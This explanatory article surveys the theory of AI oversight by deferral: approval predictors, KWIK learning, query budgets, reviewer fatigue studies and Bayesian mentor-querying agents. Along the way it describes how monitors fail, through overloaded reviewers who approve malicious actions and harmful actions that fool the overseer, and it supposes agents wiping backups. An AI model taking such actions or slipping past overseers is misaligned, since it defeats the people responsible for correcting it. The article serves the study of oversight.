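# Whether AI systems must defer to their overseers ever more often as they surpass them

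## What deferral is and when it becomes unaffordable

In AI oversight, deferral means that an automatic check passes a question to a person instead of answering it. Researchers also call this abstention, querying or asking for help. The question is usually whether the people responsible for an AI system would approve of something it is about to do. Deferral appeals to researchers because human time is scarce and AI systems act quickly. A model that has learned what its overseers approve of can settle the routine cases, so the overseers need to review only the rest.

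Deferral works as long as the check hands few actions back to the overseers. An AI system far more capable than its overseers may mostly do things unlike anything they have judged before. A check that hands back every action it can't reliably assess would then hand back nearly all of them, and the overseers would again have more to read than they can get through. Whether this has to happen is an open question, and mathematical results support both answers.

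### One action through the loop

The AI system under oversight is the *policy*, a rule that maps situations to actions. The *overseer* is the person, team or AI-assisted team whose judgement of those actions counts. The *approval predictor* is a model that predicts how the overseer would judge an action, so that nobody has to ask the overseer.

Suppose the policy is a coding agent that proposes to delete a directory of old log files on a shared server. The approval predictor receives the proposal and its context. If it could reliably predict the overseer's answer, the agent would proceed or stop accordingly, without consulting the overseer. But the overseer has approved hundreds of deletions inside the agent's own workspace and has never ruled on a shared server, so the predictor abstains and the agent waits. The overseer refuses after noticing that another team still reads those logs. The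 refusal becomes a training example, which may allow the predictor to predict the overseer's answer for the next shared directory.

An agent that defers in this sense hands the decision to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from asking the user for clarification, after which the agent still makes the decision itself.

The predictor learns about the overseer only from the questions it defers. When it approves an action itself, nobody checks the decision, so a wrong approval goes uncorrected. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes the same asymmetry in a model of deferral to human experts, where accepting a language model's answer gives no feedback on whether it was correct. In this model, the length of the experts' queue also limits how much they can review.

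The approval predictor goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who proposed in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* that an agent choose its actions by estimating how highly a particular human would rate each one. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano described a way to supervise such a system. Whenever it needs feedback, it consults the human at random, perhaps 0.001% of the time. Whether or not it consults the human, it acts on a prediction of what the human would say. Any real answer, which may arrive long afterwards, is used as training data. One person could then oversee thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. Deferral keeps the prediction but consults the human when a test finds the predictor unreliable, rather than at random, and the action must then wait for the human's answer.

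Commercial coding agents already run a simpler loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for the human approver and brings in the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer model that cut interruptions to the user from 720 to 3 in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Both products turn to the user after denials, whereas an approval predictor turns to the overseer when it is uncertain of the answer, which is harder to detect.

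### Predicting only what is known

KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is an exact version of this demand. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set it up as follows. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of them a function from questions to answers, and one of them is the truth. (This last assumption is called *realizability*.) Questions then arrive in an arbitrary order, which may be the worst order an adversary could pick. For each question the learner does one of two things:

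- It outputs a prediction, which must lie within ε of the true answer.
- It outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and then observes the answer, possibly with some noise.

A single prediction that misses by more than ε makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner outputs ⊥ must also stay under a bound that depends on ε, δ and the set of hypotheses. Without that bound the problem would be trivial, because a learner that always outputs ⊥ never makes a mistake.

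Two older standards in learning theory are weaker than KWIK learning. PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") requires accuracy only on questions from the same fixed distribution as the training examples. Mistake-bound learning allows any order of questions and tolerates a limited number of errors. Neither fits oversight well. A policy's next action depends on which of its earlier actions the predictor approved, so there is no fixed distribution, and even one wrong approval may be unacceptable. KWIK learning rules out errors under any order of questions, but the learner has to ask for more of the answers.

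Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the idea in *Reliable prediction* (2016) with an example of 100 "experts", which are rival prediction rules, one of them good. On each question, every expert gives a probability for the human's answer. If all the experts that have done well so far are within ε of each other, the learner outputs one of their predictions. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, sees the human's answer, and rewards or penalizes the experts based on their predictions.

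To simplify the example, suppose the experts answer only yes or no and the overseer is perfectly consistent. On the first question, all 100 experts predict yes. The learner predicts yes without asking, which is safe because the good expert is one of the 100. On the next question, 60 predict yes and 40 predict no. The learner asks, the overseer says no, and the 60 drop out. On a third question, 39 of the remaining experts predict yes and one predicts no. A learner that followed the majority would predict yes, but the KWIK learner asks again, because the lone dissenter may be the good expert. If the overseer says no, only that expert is left and the learner never needs to ask again. If the overseer says yes, only that expert is removed. Each question the learner asks removes at least one expert, so 99 questions are always enough. If the experts give probabilities instead, one reply does not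 refute an expert, and the learner has to ask more often to tell good experts from bad.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues connect this to a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network learned to measure brightness instead. A KWIK learner that kept both tank type and brightness open as explanations would stop and ask at the first bright picture of an American tank.

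The approach depends on a suitable list of hypotheses, which nobody has for a human overseer. Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear rules with few variables, and that the guarantees hold only if one hypothesis on the list is correct.

Much of the work on deferral avoids the problem by putting a price on questions. In the standard formula, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reproduces, the system minimizes the average of

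(1 − r) × (model's loss) + r × (expert's loss + c)

where r is 1 if it defers and 0 if it does not, and c is the cost of asking. It therefore defers whenever the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus c. Under this rule there is always a way to bring the number of questions down: raise c. The model then answers more questions that it is likely to get wrong. KWIK learning closes off that escape, because ε does not move when the overseer gets busy. The worry about runaway deferral applies in full only to predictors of this stricter kind.

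### The query budget

The *competence region* is the set of situations and actions for which the approval predictor can reliably predict the overseer's answer. It can be much larger than the set of cases the overseer has judged. Li and colleagues give a small example in which an agent moves through a network and must learn the cost of each edge. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has found that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Subtracting the second set of features from the first gives [0, 1, 1], so an edge with those features must cost 3 − 1 = 2, even though the agent has never crossed one. The agent can't derive the cost of an edge with features [0, 0, 1] from what it knows, so it has to cross one to find out. How far the competence region extends beyond past answers therefore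 depends on how strongly the hypotheses link one answer to another.

The region concerns what the overseer would *say*, which may differ from what is good. If a harmful action would fool the overseer, a system that predicts the overseer well will predict approval and act without deferring. Christiano raised this problem in *learning with catastrophes* (2016). He argued that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, so the judge should be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system. A low deferral rate therefore doesn't by itself show that oversight is good.

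The *deferral rate* is the share of actions that the predictor defers in a given period. For a predictor that defers exactly when it should, this equals the share of the policy's actions that fall outside the competence region. The *query budget* is the number of questions the overseer can answer properly in the same period. Writing d for the deferral rate, A for the number of actions and Q for the budget, oversight is affordable when

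d × A ≤ Q.

An overseer who can answer 200 questions a day can handle a deferral rate of 2% if the policy takes 10,000 actions a day, but only 0.2% if it takes 100,000. So even a constant deferral rate can overload the overseer as the policy takes more actions. The number of questions the overseer can answer may also fall. At two minutes each, 200 answers take up most of a working day. If the policy starts proposing things that take an hour to understand, the overseer can answer only six or seven questions in the same time.

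The definition of the budget includes the word "properly" because an overloaded reviewer can approve actions without checking them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second guard's reviewer is clicking through and would approve a malicious action too, so that guard is less safe than it looks. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who is fully reliable up to some capacity and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a set of 125 deliberately hard actions, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best setting sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue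 curve and did not fit it to real people, so the simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way.

There is some evidence that reviewers become less reliable as they handle more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts of a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement, so these rates may be too low for careful professionals. Still, reliability declined as Turan assumed, and even early in a session it was far below the perfect reliability Turan assumed for a fresh reviewer. The number of prompts a person can click through in a day is therefore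 a poor guide to Q.

### Christiano's puzzle

Christiano posed a mathematical puzzle about how much a very good predictor could do with very little human input. Each day the predictor answers N = 100,000 questions on a human's behalf, and the human has time to answer exactly one. A day is bad if even one of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable. The task is to choose the human's daily question so that the total number of bad days stays small.

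The puzzle measures errors in bits of log loss. A predictor that gives the correct answer probability p loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand. Christiano assumes that some unknown predictor is good enough, and that any predictor whose expected loss over a day is within 1 bit of that predictor's is also acceptable. Over any sequence of questions with answers, however long, the predictor in use loses at most R = 10 bits more than the good-enough one. The questions come from the same distribution every day.

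Picking the human's question at random is the obvious strategy, but it can take more than 2,700 years to work. On a bad day, the predictor's total loss over 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit higher than the good-enough predictor's, so a random question exposes as little as 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The predictor can accumulate 10 bits of excess loss before it must be acceptable, which can take N × R = 1,000,000 bad days.

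Christiano doubted that any strategy could get below about 1,000 bad days in the worst case. Suppose there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally plausible models of the human, which agree except that each makes one unusual prediction on a question of its own. One model is right, but on its special question the predictor agrees with the other 1,023, so it is wrong every day until someone asks the human that question. At one question a day, finding the right one can take about 1,000 days. The predictor then loses log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits on it, which is the whole allowance. In general, the worst case is the smaller of 2ᴿ and N, because if there are fewer questions than models, the human can answer every question.

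A thousand bad days is still a lot, but Christiano would have been very happy with that bound, or with any other that does not contain N, because N measures how much the system does. Under random questioning, a system that makes ten times as many predictions has ten times as many bad days before it becomes reliable. Christiano also had a harder version in mind, in which the predictor answers a large question by consulting its own predictions on smaller ones, with a separate prediction problem for every string of up to 100 bits. N is then larger than 10³⁰, which makes a bound proportional to N worthless.

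If the predictor keeps an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, and at least a thousandth of the weight is on good ones, the human can answer whichever question the hypotheses disagree on most, and there will be at most 1,000 bad days. This is close to Taylor's 100 experts. A neural network has no such list. The human could instead answer questions on which the network is uncertain, but the uncertainty may come from the human being erratic, in which case the network learns nothing from the answer. The useful questions are those on which the network does worse than the good-enough predictor would, and nobody has that predictor for comparison.

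Part of the puzzle has since been solved. In the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning to imitate a demonstrator, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for a learner with explicit hypotheses. Let p be a lower bound on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and m an upper bound on the combined prior probability of all deliberately misleading hypotheses. The learner answers when one option's probability exceeds the other's by more than m, or when no surviving hypothesis supports the other option. Otherwise it asks. Early on, each question roughly halves the surviving probability, and later each one removes at least one hypothesis, so the total is roughly log(1/m) + m/p questions, which doesn't depend on N. Christiano agreed that this settles the count for Bayesian predictors and humans whose answers involve no chance, but thought there was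 a significant probability that m/p is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the bound useless in practice.

Another assumption in the original puzzle is that future questions will resemble current ones. This may not hold for an improving policy, because it finds new kinds of plans, and the overseer's earlier answers may have little bearing on them. How does the deferral rate change when the policy becomes more capable but the overseer does not?

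## The case that deferral rates climb as policies improve

The simplest answer is that the deferral rate goes up. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A more capable policy gains its advantage by acting in ways the overseer has not judged.
2. The overseer's past answers leave the verdict on those actions open.
3. An honest predictor, meaning one that never passes off a guess as knowledge, abstains wherever the verdict is open.

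If all three hold, the share of actions that the predictor defers grows with the policy's advantage over its overseer.

As long as the coding agent writes the code its overseers would have written, nearly everything it does resembles something they have approved. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions a day, the predictor defers 100 of them, and the overseer has time for 200. A better version then replaces it and organizes the work in its own way, and 30% of its actions are of a kind nobody has ruled on. The predictor now defers 3,000 actions a day. The overseer can leave 2,800 of them unanswered or slow the new version down to about 670 actions a day, in which case it gets less done than the old one did.

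Premise 1 is too broad, because a policy can also outperform its overseers by doing familiar things faster or more consistently. For example, an agent that fixes routine bugs all night is useful without needing a new kind of judgement. The premise is plausible only for the part of the advantage that comes from ideas the overseers would not have had, and nobody knows how large that part will be.

Researchers who expect deferral to stay manageable reject different premises. Some reject premise 2, that past answers leave the verdict open. They argue either that each answer rules out hypotheses about the overseer until few conflicting ones remain, or that most new situations are close to old ones. Others challenge premise 1 and want to give overseers AI assistance so that they can judge the new kinds of action too. Still others drop premise 3 and propose asking only where an error would matter,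 and otherwise letting the predictor guess.

### Christiano's particle accelerator

The argument so far assumes that the overseer could give a sensible answer if asked. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described a case where this assumption fails. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. But refusing on those grounds means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

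Christiano thinks slow development puts people at a disadvantage, because whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources. An overseer who rejects every design they can't follow will therefore fall behind one who approves such designs.

The deferral rate stays high only if the overseer investigates each design and approves some but not others, for reasons that don't carry over to the next one. If the overseer refuses every design they don't understand, the predictor can answer "no" to such designs by itself after a few refusals. The deferral rate then falls, but the policy loses its advantage. The rate also falls if the overseer approves every design, but then nobody is overseeing the policy. An overseer who investigates is therefore the kind one would want, but investigations take time, so the query budget shrinks just as the number of questions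 grows.

### What it costs never to be wrong

The predictor has to ask fewer questions when each answer reveals more about the others. KWIK learning, in which a learner must either be right or abstain, makes it possible to count these questions.

If the answer to one question gives no information about the others, the learner can only memorize. It asks each distinct question once, so the bound is the number of possible questions. If the learner has a finite list of hypotheses, it can eliminate them as in the example of the 100 experts, and the bound is the length of the list minus one. Li and colleagues compare the two methods using the example of a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons there are 2²⁰ possible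 guest lists, just over a million, and a memorizing learner may have to ask about every one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to pick the instigator and the peacemaker, so a learner that eliminates hypotheses asks at most 379 times.

Linear rules, like the edge costs in the network example, take even fewer answers to learn. With d known features, the learner needs at most d answers, even though infinitely many weights are possible.

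All these counts assume that the answers contain no noise. For noisy linear rules, Li and colleagues give a bound of about d³/ε⁴, leaving out logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. With ten features and an error of 0.1, this is on the order of ten million questions instead of ten. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reports a much smaller bound of about d/ε², or a thousand questions here, but it applies only when the questions don't depend on the learner's earlier answers, so it doesn't cover the actions of a policy. Even a single recurring question takes many repetitions when the answers are noisy. Under Li and colleagues' bound, the learner asks 185 times to estimate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, how often an inconsistent overseer would approve one particular action.

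### Few mistakes, many questions

Some rules are easy to learn by guessing but impractical to learn by asking. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that carries over easily to oversight. Suppose a machine has three on/off switches, and therefore eight settings, and the overseer forbids exactly one setting. A learner that must always answer can predict approval every time. It is wrong once, when the forbidden setting comes up, and if somebody points out the mistake, it knows the whole rule.

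A KWIK learner can't guess, so it must ask the overseer whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree. When the policy proposes the first setting, seven of the eight hypotheses predict approval and one predicts refusal, so the learner asks. The overseer approves, which rules out one hypothesis. The second setting splits the rest six to one, and the learner asks again. In the worst order it asks seven times before it can identify the forbidden setting by elimination. With 30 switches it may have to ask 2³⁰ − 1 times, which is more than a billion. The guessing learner still makes only one mistake, which is to approve the forbidden setting.

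The same problem arises with a much more ordinary rule. Suppose the overseer approves an action only if it meets every condition on a checklist, and the learner doesn't know which of n possible conditions are on the list. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may need to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions.

To see why, suppose 40 conditions are grouped into 20 pairs and the checklist contains exactly one condition from each pair, which leaves 2²⁰ possible checklists. If the policy proposes an action that meets exactly one condition from each pair, the action passes only one of those checklists. A "no" from the overseer therefore rules out a single checklist, just as each approval ruled out a single forbidden setting. The learner can ask more than a million times before it knows what is on the list.

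The table compares worst cases for several rules. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the exact numbers of mistakes for the spending limit and the accepted range.

| What the learner has to find out | Mistakes if it must always answer | Questions if it may never be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The one forbidden setting out of 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |
| A spending limit, out of 1,024 possible limits | 10 | 1,023 |
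| The accepted range on a scale of 1,024 points, if there is one | 18 | 1,024 |
| A checklist drawn from 40 conditions | at most 41 | at least 1,048,575 |
| Ten weights in a linear rule without noise | at most 10 | 10 |

The spending limit is the closest of these to an improving policy. Suppose the overseer approves any purchase up to some limit between $1 and $1,024. If the policy proposes to spend $2, then $3, then $4, the learner has to ask every time, because the last approved amount might be the limit. With a limit of $1,024, it asks 1,023 times. A policy that always goes slightly further than before, as premise 1 suggests a better one will, produces proposals in this order.

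Other orders require far fewer questions. If the limit is $512 and the amounts arrive at random, the learner can expect to ask about 14 questions before it knows the limit. If it also asks about purchases that the policy hasn't proposed, ten questions are enough, since each can halve the range of possible limits. Choosing the questions doesn't help with the forbidden setting, however, because each question tests only one setting.

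### Allowing a few mistakes

Tolerating a few errors can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) questions, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the bound is 999,999 questions if no mistakes are allowed, 2,000 if one is, 300 if two are, and 60 if five are.

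A learner allowed one mistake asks only when at least 1,000 of the million hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each question removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 1,000 questions before its first mistake. If it makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are left. The learner then eliminates these one at a time, without further errors.

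This is a huge reduction, but it isn't clear that an approval predictor could achieve it, because the learner has to find out that it made a mistake. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, whereas nobody corrects an approval predictor's wrong approvals. There is also no second phase if the first mistake is a catastrophe.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) introduces a measure for any set of hypotheses with yes-or-no answers. For a given limit on mistakes, it gives the exact worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions. When the limit is zero, it gives the number of questions a KWIK learner needs. Li and colleagues had left open whether such a measure existed.

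Zhang and Chaudhuri also examined overseers whose answers differ from even the best hypothesis on up to *l* questions. For some finite sets of hypotheses, any learner that asks only finitely many questions can be forced to make at least *l* mistakes. If an overseer follows a simple rule with even one unpredictable exception, zero errors cannot be guaranteed, because the policy's next proposal may always be that exception.

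### When new actions drift away from old ones

The KWIK bounds are for the worst possible order of questions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, study a milder problem. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) The learner gets n labelled examples from one distribution, P, and must then predict or abstain on n cases from another, Q. Abstaining costs α, and a wrong answer costs 1. They give an algorithm whose expected loss per case is at most

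α × |P − Q| + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

Here |P − Q| is the statistical distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of hypotheses is. It is the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which the hypotheses can produce every possible combination of answers.

The second term shrinks as the overseer answers more questions from P, but the first doesn't. If 30% of a new policy's actions are kinds the overseer has never seen, and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.3. The guarantee then allows for a loss of 0.3α, which is the loss from deferring all the unfamiliar actions. This is close to what the argument for rising rates predicts.

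It is only an upper bound, though, and Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter one that distinguishes actions the overseer has rarely seen from those it has never seen. If no kind of action is more than k times as common under Q as under P, the first term can disappear, and the second becomes k times as large. The first term remains only when the policy takes new kinds of action. A policy that takes rare but familiar actions more often therefore needs more training examples, but not permanently more deferrals.

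Their paper also exposes a problem with premise 3. Kalai and Kanade point out that a learner that abstains wherever past answers don't settle the matter can end up abstaining on everything, even if P and Q are the same. Under the forbidden-setting rule, for example, the hypotheses disagree on almost every proposal if the policy never proposes the same setting twice. A predictor that strict would also defer nearly everything a weak policy did, so the rate could hardly rise as the policy improved. Kalai and Kanade's own algorithm avoids abstaining this often by minimizing the worst-case average loss, which means accepting some errors. The rate can start low and then rise only if the predictor generalizes well among familiar actions but not to new ones.

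### An overseer too complex to learn

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) shows that deferral can remain impractical even when small errors do only small harm.

In the model, an agent takes T steps. At each step it sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps safely. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own. Regret is 0 if the agent does as well as the mentor, and 1 if the mentor would certainly have avoided a catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause one.

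The model also assumes *local generalization*, which should help the agent. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Even so, the paper's Theorem 4.1 states that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as T grows. An agent whose deferral rate tends to zero is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe under some mentor who would have avoided it. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

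To construct a bad case for any such agent, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. There are two actions, and a coin flip decides which one is right in each section. The right action is always perfectly safe. The wrong action is also safe at the edges of a section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore can't infer the right action in one section from the answer in another. In a section where it has never asked, it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time.

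If there are too few sections, the agent can ask once in each and know everything. But wrong actions become almost harmless when there are as many sections as steps, since even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. Plaut and colleagues therefore set the number of sections, f, between the number of queries and the number of steps, T, at roughly the square root of their product.

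For example, let T be a million, L be 1 and the number of queries be 100. Then f is 10,000, and the agent never asks in at least 9,900 of the sections. It takes the wrong action on about 495,000 steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. The risks add up to about 12.4, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−12.4), or 4 in a million, compared with 100% for the mentor.

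### Why the theorem needs ever more complex overseers

The construction relies on mentors whose verdict in each section can be independent of their verdicts in the others. With 10,000 sections there are 2^10,000 possible mentors. Together they cover every combination of verdicts, so their VC dimension is 10,000. If the number of sections stayed at 10,000 while T grew, an agent that knew the boundaries could ask only once in each section, and its deferral rate would tend to zero without any loss of safety. The proof prevents this by using more sections, and so a more complicated mentor, for every longer run. Taken over all values of T, the set of mentors therefore has infinite VC dimension.

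A mentor with a single cut-off, such as a spending limit, could not serve as the mentor in the impossibility theorem, because one approval settles every smaller amount. Plaut and colleagues also prove that when the mentor's complexity is suitably limited, queries can become rare while regret tends to zero. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't show that any actual overseer is too complex to learn.

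Local generalization also matters because without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be catastrophic, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even with a mentor to ask, a finite VC dimension, and inputs that are spread out rather than picked by an adversary.

Neither result shows that the deferral rate *rises*. Theorem 4.1 rules out a rate that tends to zero, but it allows a rate that stays at 1% forever, which some overseers could handle. The model also doesn't represent growing capability, since the inputs come from the same interval throughout. To get a rising rate, we have to add premise 1 and suppose that a better policy takes a growing share of its actions in sections where the predictor hasn't yet queried the overseer. The sections must also be independent. If the overseer's verdicts on new kinds of plan follow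 from their verdicts on old ones, the policy can enter any number of new sections without the predictor having to query the overseer.

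## The case that questions become rare as a Bayesian learner comes to know its overseer

A KWIK learner asks so many questions in the worst case because it has to consider every surviving hypothesis, however far-fetched. A Bayesian learner instead gives each hypothesis a weight. The starting weights, which add up to 1, are the *prior*. After each observation, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The updated weights are the *posterior*. If the learner ignores hypotheses with tiny weights, fewer are left to disagree, so it can ask less often, but it runs a small risk of ignoring the true hypothesis.

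Michael Cohen, then at the University of Oxford, and several co-authors proved that questions become rare for two learners of this kind. In both designs, the overseer is a mentor who, when asked, chooses the next action instead of judging a proposed one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that relying on a mentor to step in is risky because the mentor may not notice that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have acted that way themselves.

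### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent tries to earn reward but plans for the worst. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will get, after any series of actions. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It takes its most probable world-models, starting from the top, until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%.
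2. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under the least favourable of these models, and it picks the plan for which this figure is highest. The figure, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the agent's pessimistic value, Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and works out the reward X that such a mentor would earn in such a world.
4. It draws a random positive number Z, and lets the mentor act if X is greater than Y + Z or if Y is 0.

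Suppose Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers when Z is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. The more the mentor might gain over the agent's own cautious plan, the more likely the agent is to defer. The agent needs the mentor because its pessimism makes it avoid anything new, so on its own it would never learn which of its estimates were too pessimistic.

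Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, meaning that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models. They prove that in the long run the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. The second result follows from the first because the agent defers when the mentor might do much better, and eventually it has no reason to expect that.

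They also prove that the agent is unlikely to cause something that has never happened before. Suppose nobody has ever wiped a company's backups. The agent's world-models include a variant of the true one that matches it exactly until someone wipes the backups, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as the backups survive, both models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If β is close enough to 1, the variant is always among the models the agent considers. Every plan that wipes the backups then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or defers, even if nobody has told it that backups matter. The argument works for any event that a world-model can test for within its computing time.

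The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is the variant's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. But a higher β includes more world-models, which can only lower the pessimistic value and so gives the agent more occasions to defer.

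The theorem gives no time by which deferral becomes rare, so an overseer with a query budget can't use it to predict how many questions to expect. An agent that deferred at every step for a million years and only then began to act by itself would satisfy the theorem. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they knew of none on performance in environments this general, where a single action can lead to an inescapable trap.

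### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtained a number by giving the learner an easier task. Their imitator doesn't pursue reward. It only tries to act as the overseer, here called the demonstrator, would have acted. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. It updates their weights only at steps where the demonstrator acts. At each step:

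1. The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

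For example, suppose that α is 0.05 and the imitator has to decide what to do with old log files.

| Model | Weight | Probability of deleting | Probability of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70% | 30% |
| B | 0.30 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| D | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

Model D has only 1% of the combined weight, which is less than α, so the imitator drops it. Among the remaining models, the lowest probability is 10% for deleting the files and 30% for archiving them. The imitator takes each action with that probability and asks the other 60% of the time. If later answers count against model C and the imitator drops it too, the lowest probability for deleting rises to 60%, the one for archiving stays at 30%, and the imitator asks only 10% of the time.

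This rule also handles erratic overseers, who caused trouble in Christiano's puzzle. If all the kept models predict that the demonstrator will choose between two actions by flipping a coin, the lowest probability for each action is 50%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of asking a question, so the imitator flips a coin too. It asks only when its models disagree.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes one that the demonstrator would never take. The probability that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is now the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. This bound follows from a general property of Bayesian learning. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior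 weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, the probability that the true model ever drops out is at most 1%.

A larger α can be disastrous. If ten billion models have equal weights and α is one in ten thousand, the imitator keeps only ten thousand models, and the true one is almost certainly not among them.

### How fast the questions become rare

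Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper limits how often the imitator asks:

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Here θₜ is the probability that the imitator asks at step t, E is the average over all randomness in the process, |A| is the number of available actions, and α and w are as before. The sum on the left runs over infinitely many steps but is finite, so the probability of asking must tend to zero.

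The cubes appear because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues prove the same bound on the sum of the *squares* of the leftover probabilities for a predictor that sees the choice at every step. The imitator asks with probability θₜ, which multiplies each square by another θₜ.

The imitator may ask infinitely many questions even when the sum of cubes is finite. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. The total would grow without limit while the deferral rate tended to zero. In general, if the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is B, the average deferral rate over the first T steps is at most the cube root of B/T. If B is 1,000, the average rate over a billion steps is at most 1%.

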